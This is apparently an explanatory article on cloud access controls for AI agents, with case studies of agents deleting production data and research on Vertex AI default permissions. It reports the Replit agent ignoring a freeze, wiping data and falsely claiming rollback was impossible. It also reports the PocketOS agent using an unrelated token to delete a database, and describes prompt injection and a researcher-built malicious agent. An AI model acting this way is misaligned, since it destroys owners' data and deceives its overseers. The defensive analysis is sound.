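# Access policies for AI agents on cloud platforms

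## How AI agents get access on cloud platforms

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and makes tool calls to reach a goal. A tool call is a structured request to a program or service, with a name and input values, such as an instruction to refund $38 on order 4417. Companies run agents on cloud platforms, often alongside the databases and payment systems the agents use. An access policy is the set of rules that determines which of an agent's requests are allowed. It has to permit enough for the agent to finish its work while limiting the possible damage to what the owner accepts. It also has to produce a record that lets people reconstruct what the agent did.

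Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells its agent platform as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Google's counterpart, Vertex AI, became part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on April 22, 2026. Vertex AI Agent Engine, the component that runs agents, became Agent Runtime. Google Cloud was still using the new platform name in late November. In code, agent identifiers still contain the older terms "aiplatform" and "reasoningEngines".

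| Job | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | Runtime | Agent Runtime |
| Identity and credentials | Identity | Agent Identity |
| Checkpoint for tool calls | Gateway | Agent Gateway |
| Rules on tool calls | Policy | Semantic governance policies |
| Traces of what agents did | Observability | Agent Observability |

AWS announced several more products on December 1, 2026. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) covers three previews: IAM for Agents, which gives each agent its own identity; Greenlight, which turns written rules into automatic checks; and Amazon Bedrock Gateway, which caps spending on models. Bedrock Gateway does a different job from AgentCore's Gateway, which handles tool calls.

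### The path of one request

Suppose a shop has an agent that handles refunds. The agent has separate tools for looking up orders, sending money back and writing to customers. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for their $38 back.

The shop's website needs a credential to pass this message to the agent. A credential is anything that proves identity or authority to a service, such as a key, a certificate or a token. A service issues a token for a limited time and often for a limited set of actions, called the token's scope. According to AWS, an agent on AgentCore Runtime accepts either requests signed with AWS's method or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed text that carries statements about its holder. A single runtime cannot accept both. The message opens a session, which is one continuous run of the agent. The platform keeps each session in a sandbox, an isolated computing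 environment that limits what the code inside it can reach.

The model reads the message, its instructions and the descriptions of its tools, then produces a tool call to look up order 4417. The call is only text, and other software has to carry it out. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. On AWS, the call can pass through a gateway, a checkpoint outside the agent that applies rules such as a cap on the size of a refund. According to AWS's *Overview* of AgentCore, its Gateway can also turn a company's existing programming interfaces into MCP tools, so the shop doesn't have to rebuild its order system.

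Next the platform attaches a credential, which ties the request to a principal, meaning the person, program or agent in whose name it goes out. Ordinary programs usually run under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. They get their permissions through roles, which are named sets of permissions that a principal can hold or take on. Google can instead give the refund agent its own identity. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that Google's software library uses this identity automatically, so the developer does not have to handle the credential. Google also binds the agent's token to a certificate, so anyone who copies the token and tries it from another environment gets an error. For services outside the cloud, such as the shop's payment company, AWS offers a vault for users' tokens and a separate store for keys.

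The agent may also act for someone. A support clerk who starts the agent can pass authority to it, and the agent can pass some of that authority to another agent. This is called delegation.

Identity and access management (IAM), the cloud service that decides which principals may do what, now checks the request against the applicable policies. If they permit the lookup, the database returns the order and the model reads it. The refund call then goes through the same steps. AgentCore Identity verifies every request independently, according to AWS's *Overview of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity*, so permission for the lookup does not carry over to the refund.

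Finally, the platform writes a log entry, in CloudTrail on AWS or in Cloud Logging on Google Cloud. On Google Cloud, the company has to turn the logging on. Google Cloud records both the agent and the user when an agent acts on a user's behalf, and only the agent when it acts on its own authority. These entries make up the audit trail, which people can use to reconstruct who did what, when and under which authority.

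### Allow rules, deny rules and default deny

IAM denies requests by default, except those from the account's root user, which has full access. A policy must explicitly allow any other request, and an explicit deny overrides any allow (AWS, 2025). Administrators can therefore stop the refund agent from deleting orders either by leaving deletion out of every allow rule, which produces an implicit deny, or by writing a deny rule that names it.

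Leaving an action out of an agent's permissions is not equivalent to explicitly denying it. AWS lets administrators put a permissions boundary around a principal. According to AWS, the principal then has only the permissions that appear in both its own policies and the boundary. If the agent's role allows reading, refunding and deleting orders, but the boundary allows only reading and refunding, the agent cannot delete orders. However, a policy attached to the resource, here the order database, can grant access directly to a role session in the same account. A role session is the temporary principal created when a program takes on a role. AWS says that an implicit deny (a missing permission) in the role's policies or boundary does not limit such a grant, but an explicit deny does. An explicit deny is therefore safer for actions the agent must never take.

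Google's system has the same two kinds of rule, which it calls allow policies and deny policies, and one deny policy can cover every agent in an organization. Google also has the principal access boundary, which limits an agent to certain resources, such as one folder of projects, regardless of its other permissions. AWS extended a comparable control to agents in November 2026. An organization can now use resource control policies to limit access to all of its AgentCore resources at once, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026).

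All these rules control which principals can take which actions on which resources. They can allow the refund agent to call the refund tool, but they can't be used to check whether a particular customer is owed $38.

### Where the decision falls and where it takes effect

Deciding whether to allow a request and enforcing that decision are separate jobs, and different software can do them. In AgentCore, Policy holds the rules and Gateway intercepts each tool call before it runs. Google's semantic governance policies compare an agent's proposed tool calls with the user's intent and the company's rules. According to Google Cloud, these policies have a dry-run mode that lets administrators see the decisions in the logs before enforcing them on live traffic. In this mode, a refund that breaks a rule would be logged with a decision against it but would still go through.

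A sound access decision is therefore worth little if a request can bypass the enforcement point. Suppose the refund agent can run shell commands, reach the open internet and read the payment company's key from a file. It could then send a refund request straight to the payment company, avoiding the gateway's rules. Security engineers call the remedy complete mediation, which means checking every access. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues apply this and other classic security principles to agents in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). They find complete mediation hard to achieve because it is unclear at which level the check belongs. For example, an agent that operates a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks makes little sense. One system they discuss, ceLLMate, enforces its rules on the messages the browser sends to websites, where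 the same action has a recognizable meaning. The check is easier to place for the refund agent because its tools already have meaningful names and inputs.

### Why existing roles fit agents badly

A developer who writes an ordinary program knows what it will do. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the Android phone system, where an app performs a fixed set of tasks, its developer picks permissions from a list, and anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them. An agent's behavior comes from a plain-language task description, which can change partway through. In their example, an agent is told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. It needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The system could erase the agent's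 working memory and restart it with new permissions, which is secure but loses what the agent has learned. It could instead adjust the permissions during the task, but by then the agent has read text that an outsider may have written.

Roles designed for people have a different flaw. An employer can give a support clerk broad access because the clerk has judgment, works at human speed and can lose the job. An agent given the clerk's role gets the same access without those restraints. KBY Technologies quote AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for" and call this least privilege. But the principle is weaker than least privilege, which limits a principal to the permissions its present job needs. Issuing one refund requires far fewer permissions than a clerk may need over a year. Sharing a role increases the risk. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*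 (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on IAM for Agents, describes companies whose programs and agents all use one role, so that a break-in at one of them exposes the whole system.

The text that an agent reads can also change what it does, and owners often want it to. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that in the GitLab case, an agent may discover that issue 745 depends on another issue and sensibly summarize both. Tool descriptions are outside text too, and an agent that ignored them could not use its tools. The refund agent has to let a customer's message affect which order it looks up, but must not let the message determine who gets paid. The form of the text does not distinguish the influence the agent should allow from the influence it should refuse.

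How much this matters depends on the agent. A refund agent with three tools behaves almost like fixed code, so a developer can write an acceptable access role for it in advance. Nobody can do that for an agent with a browser and an open-ended task.

### Three causes of harm

The simplest cause is an honest mistake, such as misreading an order number and refunding the wrong customer. Small error rates add up over long runs. At AWS's 2026 conference, its chief executive, Matt Garman, said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35% (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). The exact figure is nearer 37%, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the whole run. Refunds are short jobs, so at the same error rate, an agent that makes five calls per refund would get about five refunds in every thousand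 wrong. The shop's main concern is then how much each wrong refund can cost.

In prompt injection, an agent wrongly follows an instruction contained in data it reads. For example, a customer could attach a receipt with a line in tiny print telling the agent to refund the last ten orders to a new card. The credential and the tool call are both valid, so IAM allows the refunds if the role permits them on those orders. Training a model to ignore such text helps, but Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this kind of defense works only with some probability. An attacker can search for the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate guard gets wrong.

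Even without an attacker or a mistake, a model can cause harm by pursuing something its owner did not ask for. For example, training might leave the refund agent with a strong tendency to close conversations quickly. Because paying is the quickest way to close one, the agent would pay people who are owed nothing, and each refund would look normal in the log.

These causes differ in how strict a policy they require. An agent that hits a limit by mistake usually stops there. An attacker, or a capable model with a goal of its own, can try ten 50-dollar refunds after a 500-dollar refund is refused. Deliberate evasion is also a problem for the audit trail. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) separates an engineer's activity from that of an agent on the same laptop by using labels that coding agents attach to the programs they start. Steele reasons that agents are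 generally not malicious and do not hide. That is reasonable for mistakes, but a hijacked agent might remove the label.

### Four requirements and what they cost

Least privilege comes first because it limits the harm from all three causes. A policy can get it wrong by granting a permission the task does not need (an over-grant) or withholding one it does need (an under-grant). If the refund agent cannot read the courier's tracking records, it cannot check a customer's claim that a parcel never arrived, and the case waits for a clerk. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between security and performance that someone has to settle again for each task.

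Credentials should also expire. An agent that runs commands can come across a key while looking for a bug. *How OIDC workload identity works* (Allam, 2026) explains that the key is then in the text sent to the model's provider and in the session's logs. A token that expires within minutes is less dangerous there than a key that works for years. However, expiry can interrupt long jobs. According to 林, IAM for Agents issues JWTs that last at most one hour. Google lets an agent run for up to seven days. A seven-day job would need 168 one-hour tokens in succession, and it would stop partway through if one renewal failed.

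Containment measures such as sandboxes, resource boundaries, spending caps and human approval limit how far damage spreads, but each can also stop legitimate work. KBY Technologies reports that when a budget in Amazon Bedrock Gateway runs out, requests stop before they reach a model, so an agent can stop after promising a refund but before paying it. Human approval takes the most time. Mzekandaba writes that most organizations have people check each step an agent takes, which means a customer with a cracked kettle has to wait for office hours.

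A strict audit trail requires storage and also delays work. If the shop requires a record before any money moves, each refund has to wait until its log entry is safely stored, and a fault in the logging system halts every refund. The shop could let refunds proceed without waiting for the log, but the record may then lack entries that investigators later need.

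## Production data deleted by agents with valid permissions

In 2025 and 2026, agents deleted live data or took services offline at several companies with no attacker involved. The agents held valid credentials for production, the systems that customers depend on. The access checks worked as designed, because the policies allowed what the agents tried to do.

How much harm such a mistake does depends largely on whether it is reversible, meaning that the owner can restore the earlier state completely and soon enough to matter. If the refund agent wrongly marks an order as returned, a clerk can change it back, but if it sends $38 to the wrong card, the shop has to ask a stranger to return the money. Whether a deletion is reversible depends on whether the system keeps a copy and for how long. Even a full restoration recovers only the data. If a shop gets its order records back after two days,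 its customers have still had to wait that long for refunds.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, a software investor and founder of the business community SaaStr, had spent nine days working on a web app with the agent. The app and its database of executive contacts both ran on Replit, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post quoting an account based on an interview with Replit's chief executive. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran database commands anyway and wiped the live data. The data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

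The agent worked inside the platform that hosted the database, and its ordinary access extended to the live data, so it did not need to steal a key. Fortune calls the freeze a protective measure, but the agent evidently could still run destructive commands during it, so the freeze worked only as long as the agent followed it.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Vanlightly recounts on an engineering blog that Lemkin tried it anyway and got the data back. Lemkin also complained that the agent had fabricated reports and user data (SFist, 2025). An owner who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data, so recovery instructions need to come from a source other than the agent.

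### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses internally. The Financial Times reported that AWS engineers let Kiro change a system in mid-December, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" that the service ran on. A 13-hour interruption followed. GeekWire, which covered both sides of the dispute, notes that the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

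Amazon disputes the explanation and, in a public rebuttal, blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." It said the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of its 39 regions: Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Databases and other core services kept working, Amazon said, and no customer inquired about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. A spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless users configure it otherwise, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

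Amazon says that someone misconfigured a role. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* relays the report that the AI tools had the same permissions as staff and skipped the usual approval. In both versions the role allowed more than AWS wanted the agent to do, which is an over-grant, so the difference between them matters less for an access policy than it seems to. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same interruption. The role did make that possible, but an agent can still make a bad outcome more likely, since few engineers would repair a cost-reporting tool by deleting everything it runs on. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review before anyone gets production access, applies whichever version is right.

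### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Crane, gave a detailed account of the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Cursor ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, or storage disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

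The agent searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway's API. The request deleted the production database in nine seconds, along with the backups stored in the same volume.

Railway published its own version of events in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had account-wide scope, the broadest Railway offers. The API deleted the volume immediately, although anyone who deleted it through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

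Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. These scopes limit where a token works. Abdelwahab mentioned finer permissions only for outside apps that act for a user, and described no ordinary token that can manage domains but not delete volumes. Web domains usually belong to the live service, so a token limited to the production environment would have suited Crane's purpose but might still have allowed the agent to delete the production database.

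PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to pick up cars from rental companies that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who don't set up backups. On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The lasting harm was therefore the disrupted weekend and the repair work.

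When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what led to the request, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterward whether or not it is accurate. Written rules against destructive commands were in place and did not stop the deletion, which is more useful to know than the agent's explanation. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system.

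### Five limits tested against the three incidents

The table compares what five limits would have done if software outside the agent had enforced them. The entries are judgments based on the published accounts, and those for Kiro are the least certain because AWS has released little detail.

| Limit | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower credential | Would have prevented the deletion | Would have prevented the outage | Would have prevented the deletion if the token covered only domains or only staging |
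| Separate test and live systems | Would have prevented the deletion if the agent could reach only the test copy | Might have exposed the plan in a trial run | Would have prevented the deletion if staging could not use live credentials |
| Block on irreversible actions | Would have prevented the deletion | Would have prevented the outage | Would have prevented the deletion |
| Delay on irreversible actions | Would have made recovery easier | Might have shortened the outage | Would have prevented the data loss and shortened the disruption |
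| Backups outside the agent's reach | Could only have reduced the loss | Might have shortened the outage | Could only have reduced the loss |

A narrower credential looks like the best fix in these cases, partly because it is clear in hindsight which permission to remove. Lemkin's agent had to change a database to build the app, so a read-only credential from the first day would have prevented the deletion but also stopped the project. A better policy would have withdrawn the agent's write access to live data when the freeze began. Adjusting permissions to each task in this way is difficult, and researchers have tested several methods for it. The PocketOS case shows that an agent's real permissions include those of every key it can find. Even a carefully written role would not have helped as long as the agent could read the file containing Crane's token.

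**Separating test and live systems** requires production to reject every credential available on the test side. PocketOS had a staging environment, but an agent working there could read a token that also worked in production. Companies commonly prevent this by putting the two systems in separate cloud accounts, so that an agent that confuses them gets an error message instead of deleting live data. Newer models still confuse them. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for the test one, and backups saved only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Separation helps less when the job itself is to repair a live system, as it seems to have been with Kiro.

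The same reasoning applies to two live projects that share one setup. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes how Claude Code wiped the AWS infrastructure behind a course platform, DataTalks.Club. Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS and wanted the two to share infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised against this, but Grigorev did not think separate setups were worth the trouble and cost. The agent later proposed a command to remove some duplicate resources, and the command also removed the course platform. BestHub's summary of the post says that Grigorev approved the command, so human review did not prevent the deletion.

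**A block or a delay** targets the few actions that an owner cannot undo. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to every deletion made through the API. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the loss, so the delay would have left almost two days to undo it. It would do little if the owner noticed after a week or if the agent's credential could also cancel the delay. The delay also has to cover every way of deleting data. Railway's dashboard already had it, but the agent used an older part of the API that did not, which is a failure of complete mediation.

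Blocks and delays also have drawbacks. If a customer asks the shop to erase their personal data, a block on deletion means a person has to do it, and a delay keeps the data for two more days. The shop could hold the refund agent's large refunds for an hour so that a clerk can cancel them before the payment becomes irreversible, but honest customers would wait longer.

**Backups** help recover deleted data only if the credential that deleted the data cannot delete them too. In both the PocketOS and Grigorev incidents, the credential that deleted the data could also delete the backups, and Grigorev's visible snapshots disappeared with the database. According to BestHub, AWS found a hidden snapshot and restored it within 24 hours, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Neither owner had known that the provider still held a usable copy, so their recoveries are weak evidence of how well other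 companies would do. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says that the agent had access to the production server and that the deletion erased months of work.

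The refund shop can easily protect its order database. The agent never needs to delete an order, so an explicit deny on deletion won't interfere with its work, and the shop can keep its backups in an account that the agent's role cannot reach. Payments need different protection because the shop can use a backup to identify a refund sent to the wrong person, but not to recover the money.

### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

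Cyera, which sells data and AI security products, has tried to count such incidents in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). The report draws on 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, collected from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions of production failures. The research team used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean, filter and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which, by the report's main definition, AI systems directly harmed an organization with no outside attacker.

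The largest category, real-world damage, has 137 incidents. In 65 of these, an agent deleted data, code or cloud resources. Halamish and Tokarev say most of these deletions involved coding agents that ran without a confirmation step. Another 30 incidents disrupted services or physical systems, 23 involved unnoticed corruption of data or code, and 19 caused financial loss, including three separate $47,000 bills from agents stuck in loops.

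The report's totals are not fully reliable. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344, and the report does not explain the difference. It also gives a second definition of the 188 cases, as those that directly involved corporate production environments. Some of its examples are complaints that users posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it counts robotaxi breakdowns alongside deleted databases. The report says that some recent PocketOS data was permanently lost, although Crane had announced the recovery a month earlier.

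Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents, but greater public interest in such stories could also have raised the count. A failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many agents were running. The true number of incidents is probably higher, since companies have little reason to publicize a mistake they have repaired. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject, as its *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a blog series that promotes the launch of its product Agent Guardian.

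The report recommends that an agent never have more permissions than the user it represents. That rule would not have protected PocketOS's database, because the token belonged to Crane, who had permission to delete the database.

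## Default permissions on Google Vertex AI

An agent on Google's Vertex AI could have more access than its job required as soon as it was deployed, because Google supplied its identity and permissions by default. PocketOS's coding agent, by contrast, had to search through files before it found a token that could delete the database. In early 2026, two teams of security researchers ran their own tests and showed how far the Vertex AI agents' default access reached. Neither team reported an attack on a real customer.

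### The service agent and its preset role

If a developer deploys an agent on Vertex AI Agent Engine (now Agent Runtime) without choosing an identity for it, the agent runs as a service agent. This is a service account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can work inside a customer's project. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, the default account for agents is the AI Platform Reasoning Engine Service Agent. It has a preset role, and Google decides which permissions that role contains.

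In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* listed 56 permissions for the role. They let an agent call a model, but also deploy or delete the endpoints through which other programs reach models. The agent can also read and delete stored conversations, write logs, and fetch a token for reading linked code repositories. Four of the permissions apply to Cloud Storage, where companies keep files in containers called buckets, and let the agent list every bucket in the project and read every file.

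Google Cloud says that a running resource has its own identity, separate from its creator's, so the agent's permissions do not depend on who deployed it. It also says that permission to create an agent "implies read access" to the project's stored files. A junior developer at the refund shop who cannot open the bucket of customer receipts could therefore deploy an agent that can read them.

Agents in the same project that use the default also share one account. If the shop gives that account access to the order database so that the refund agent can use it, a marketing agent in the same project gets access too. An administrator may not notice, because Google's IAM page shows service agents only after someone ticks a box to include roles granted by Google.

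### The customer's project and Google's own

Google Cloud groups resources into projects, and a role usually applies within one project. Unit 42's *Double Agents* distinguishes three kinds of project. The consumer project belongs to the customer and holds its data. The producer project belongs to Google and hosts the Vertex AI service. Each deployed agent runs in a dedicated tenant project that Google manages.

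The refund agent's code would therefore run on Google's side of the boundary, while the receipts it reads are on the customer's side. The service agent connects the two because its credential is available where the refund agent runs and has permissions in the consumer project. The customer can set the credential's permissions in that project, but only Google can set them in the other projects.

### What the researchers could reach

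In January, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber reported in *Double Agent* that people with few permissions could gain those of a service agent. They describe the problem as a confused deputy, a program that ends up using its broad authority for someone who lacks it.

In Agent Engine, a person who had only permission to update an existing agent could obtain the service agent's access and read all chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and the files in the project's buckets. A contractor hired to maintain the code of the shop's refund agent could have read customers' conversations with the shop's other agents and any order lists exported to storage.

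The second finding concerned Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads large computing jobs across many machines. A person with only the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is intended for read-only access, could take full control of the main machine in a Ray cluster and obtain the access of another default account, the Custom Code Service Agent. They could then read and write data in storage buckets, logs and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The account's role also included permission to obtain credentials for other service accounts, but the scope of the account's token blocked those requests.

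In March, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined what a malicious agent could do with the default role. A company might deploy such an agent without knowing it is malicious, since developers share ready-made agents online. Unit 42 built one in a controlled environment and used the service agent's credential to read the data in every storage bucket in the consumer project.

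The same credential also worked on Google's side, where it let the researchers download restricted container images, the packaged software at the core of Agent Engine, from repositories that ordinary customer accounts could not open. They could also list other restricted images they had not known existed. In the tenant project, they could read the agent's deployment files, which contained the names of internal Google projects and buckets. They tried to open one of those buckets but lacked permission.

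The token's scopes also included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. A request needs a matching IAM permission as well, which Google does not grant by default, so the scopes alone did not expose anyone's mail. But customers could not narrow the scopes, so if an administrator later granted too broad a permission, the scopes would not limit the damage the way they had in the Ray case.

The default role put stored files at risk of disclosure, but it contains no permission to change or delete them, so an agent could not have used it to cause a loss like the one at PocketOS. The role does allow an agent to delete model endpoints, which could interrupt a service, and chat sessions, which investigators might need.

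An attacker also has to get harmful code into the agent. A customer is unlikely to do this to the refund agent by hiding an instruction in a receipt, because none of the agent's three tools runs code. The risk comes mainly from people who can change the agent and from third-party software. An agent with a tool for running code is more exposed.

### Google's replies and later changes

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended" and forwarded their report to its product team to determine whether a fix was needed. Shparaga and Hasson therefore advised customers to restrict the permission to update agents, let only people who need the computing clusters view them, and use Google's threat detection for Agent Engine.

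Google's answer is easier to defend for Agent Engine than for Ray, since anyone who can rewrite a program can usually use its access, on any cloud. But the default bypasses Google's safeguard for this. A developer needs a separate role, Service Account User, to deploy an agent with their company's own service account, but needs only permission to create the agent if it uses the default service agent. The defense is even weaker for Ray, because a role for viewing should not let its holder write to a database.

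In response to Unit 42, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses resources, accounts and agents. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account, which should hold only the permissions their AI agent needs. Google confirmed that existing controls prevent the service agent from altering the production versions of the restricted images, so an attacker could not use it to plant code in other customers' agents. Unit 42 does not report that Google withdrew the credential's read access to the images.

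Google also changed the deployment process in its Agent Development Kit, the software library the researchers used to build their agent. Unit 42 notes that its test code may no longer work as a result, but this does not mean that Google narrowed the role's permissions. The title of SecurityWeek's article, *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents*, sounds more conclusive than the response the article describes, which consists of the revised documentation, the advice about service accounts and the existing protection for images.

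Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, a Chinese version of the access-control documentation from May 2025, already listed several service agents and their preset roles. Better documentation helps administrators who read it, but it doesn't change the permissions of an agent deployed with the default settings. In July 2026, the table of service agents in the English version still omitted the one that deployed agents use by default, although its role appeared elsewhere in the document.

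There is no sign that Google changed agents that were already running. Google Cloud's release notes from March 31 to November 23, 2026 don't mention narrowing the default role or moving existing agents to another identity. The two security fixes in the notes are for other flaws, one in the storage of model files and one in web applications made with Agent Studio. Google may edit a role without announcing it in the release notes, but the role still had all four storage permissions in July. Since April, Google has generally offered a separate identity for each agent, with narrower default access, but developers have to request it.

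### Why broad defaults persist

Google has to write the default role before it knows what an agent will do or which bucket will hold the shop's receipts. A role that covers every bucket works for any agent that reads files, whereas all of those agents would fail if the role covered no buckets. Deployment can also involve storage, because Google's library first uploads the agent's code to a bucket if the agent exists only as an object in the developer's program, but that would justify access to only one bucket.

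A missing permission causes an error that the developer sees at once, but an unnecessary one may go unnoticed for years. In *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer's deployed agent could not call another Google service, and the developer did not know which account the agent was running as. One reply suggested granting the missing permission to the default service agent. This would probably have fixed the problem, but it would also have given the permission to every other agent on the same account. Each such fix can add to the permissions that all agents on a default account share.

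Customers may once have been unable to specify a different service account for Agent Engine deployments, according to a reply in another thread, *Credential error during agent builder deployment*. By April 2026, Google's set-up instructions included that option.

The default role is also convenient only for some agents. It works immediately for an agent that chats and reads files, but it includes no database permissions. If the shop's orders were in BigQuery, the refund agent would fail on its first order lookup, even though it could read every file in the project. The default would grant this agent file access it doesn't need and omit the database access it does, so the shop would still have to work out some of the permissions.

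Using one's own service account takes more work. According to Google Cloud, the administrator creates the account, grants it the Vertex AI User role and any other permissions the agent's code requires, gives the developer permission to use it, and specifies it at deployment. If the account belongs to a different project, the administrator must do further configuration and make sure that project does not enforce an organization rule against using service accounts across projects, which means giving up one protection to gain another. Each new tool requires another review of the permissions, and a missing permission stops the agent until someone finds the omission.

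Even this does not guarantee least privilege. Vertex AI User is the same role Google tells developers to request for their own work with Agent Engine, so it probably includes more than a refund agent needs. Google Cloud recommends custom roles because the ready-made ones often contain unnecessary permissions. The shop should also avoid using one custom account for all its agents, since that would bring back the sharing problem.

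### A narrower role for the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent reads customers' receipts from one bucket and needs no memory of them after a conversation ends. The administrator could create a service account for this agent alone, with a custom role. The table compares the default role, as it stood in July 2026, with an example replacement. The shop would have to test the replacement on a staging copy, because the agent's software may need a permission not obvious from the agent's job.

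| Purpose | Before: default role | After: refund agent's own role |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 9 permissions, including `aiplatform.endpoints.deploy` and `aiplatform.endpoints.delete` | `aiplatform.endpoints.predict` |
| Conversations | 7 permissions, including `aiplatform.sessions.delete` | The other 6, without deletion |
| Long-term memory | 7 permissions to create, read, change and delete memories | None |
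| Stored files | `storage.buckets.get`, `storage.buckets.list`, `storage.objects.get` and `storage.objects.list` for the whole project | `storage.objects.get` for the receipts bucket |
| Source code | 3 permissions, including `developerconnect.gitRepositoryLinks.fetchReadToken` | None |
| Logs, metrics and traces | 10 permissions | `logging.logEntries.create`, `monitoring.timeSeries.create` and `telemetry.traces.write` |
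| Use of the project's quota | `serviceusage.services.use` | `serviceusage.services.use` |
| Tool registry, text filter and project details | 15 permissions | None |

This reduces the role from 56 permissions to 12. The agent can still call its model, follow a conversation, look at a receipt and write to the logs, but it can no longer delete the conversations that show what it did. If the shop uses Model Armor, Google's filter for prompts and responses, it should keep the permissions for that too.

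The administrator would then add read access to the order database and to the payment company's key, which the shop can keep in Google's Secret Manager. Google Cloud's *搭配 Agent Runtime 使用代理身分* warns against giving the default service agent access to secrets, probably because every agent running on that account could then read the payment key.

Chat sessions are harder to separate, because they are not among the few types of resource that Google Cloud lists as ones to which a customer can grant access one by one. Permission to read sessions therefore probably covers those of every agent in the project. The shop could put the refund agent in its own project, but would then have another project to administer.

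After deployment, the administrator can check the agent's `effectiveIdentity` field to confirm that it runs under the new account. The default service agent keeps its role even after the refund agent stops using it, so anyone with permission to create agents could still deploy one that reads every bucket. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* explains how to revoke roles from a service agent. The administrator first needs to find any other agents that depend on the service agent, because revoking its roles could stop them from working.

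## Separate identities and expiring credentials for agents

A service account that only the refund agent uses can have narrow permissions. But as with other service accounts, an administrator can later assign it to other programs, and a developer may be able to create a key for it that works for years. Google and AWS now offer identities that belong to a single agent, with credentials that expire within hours or minutes. A separate identity lets the owner grant or withdraw one agent's access without affecting the others, and the expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential.

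### Google's Agent Identity, step by step

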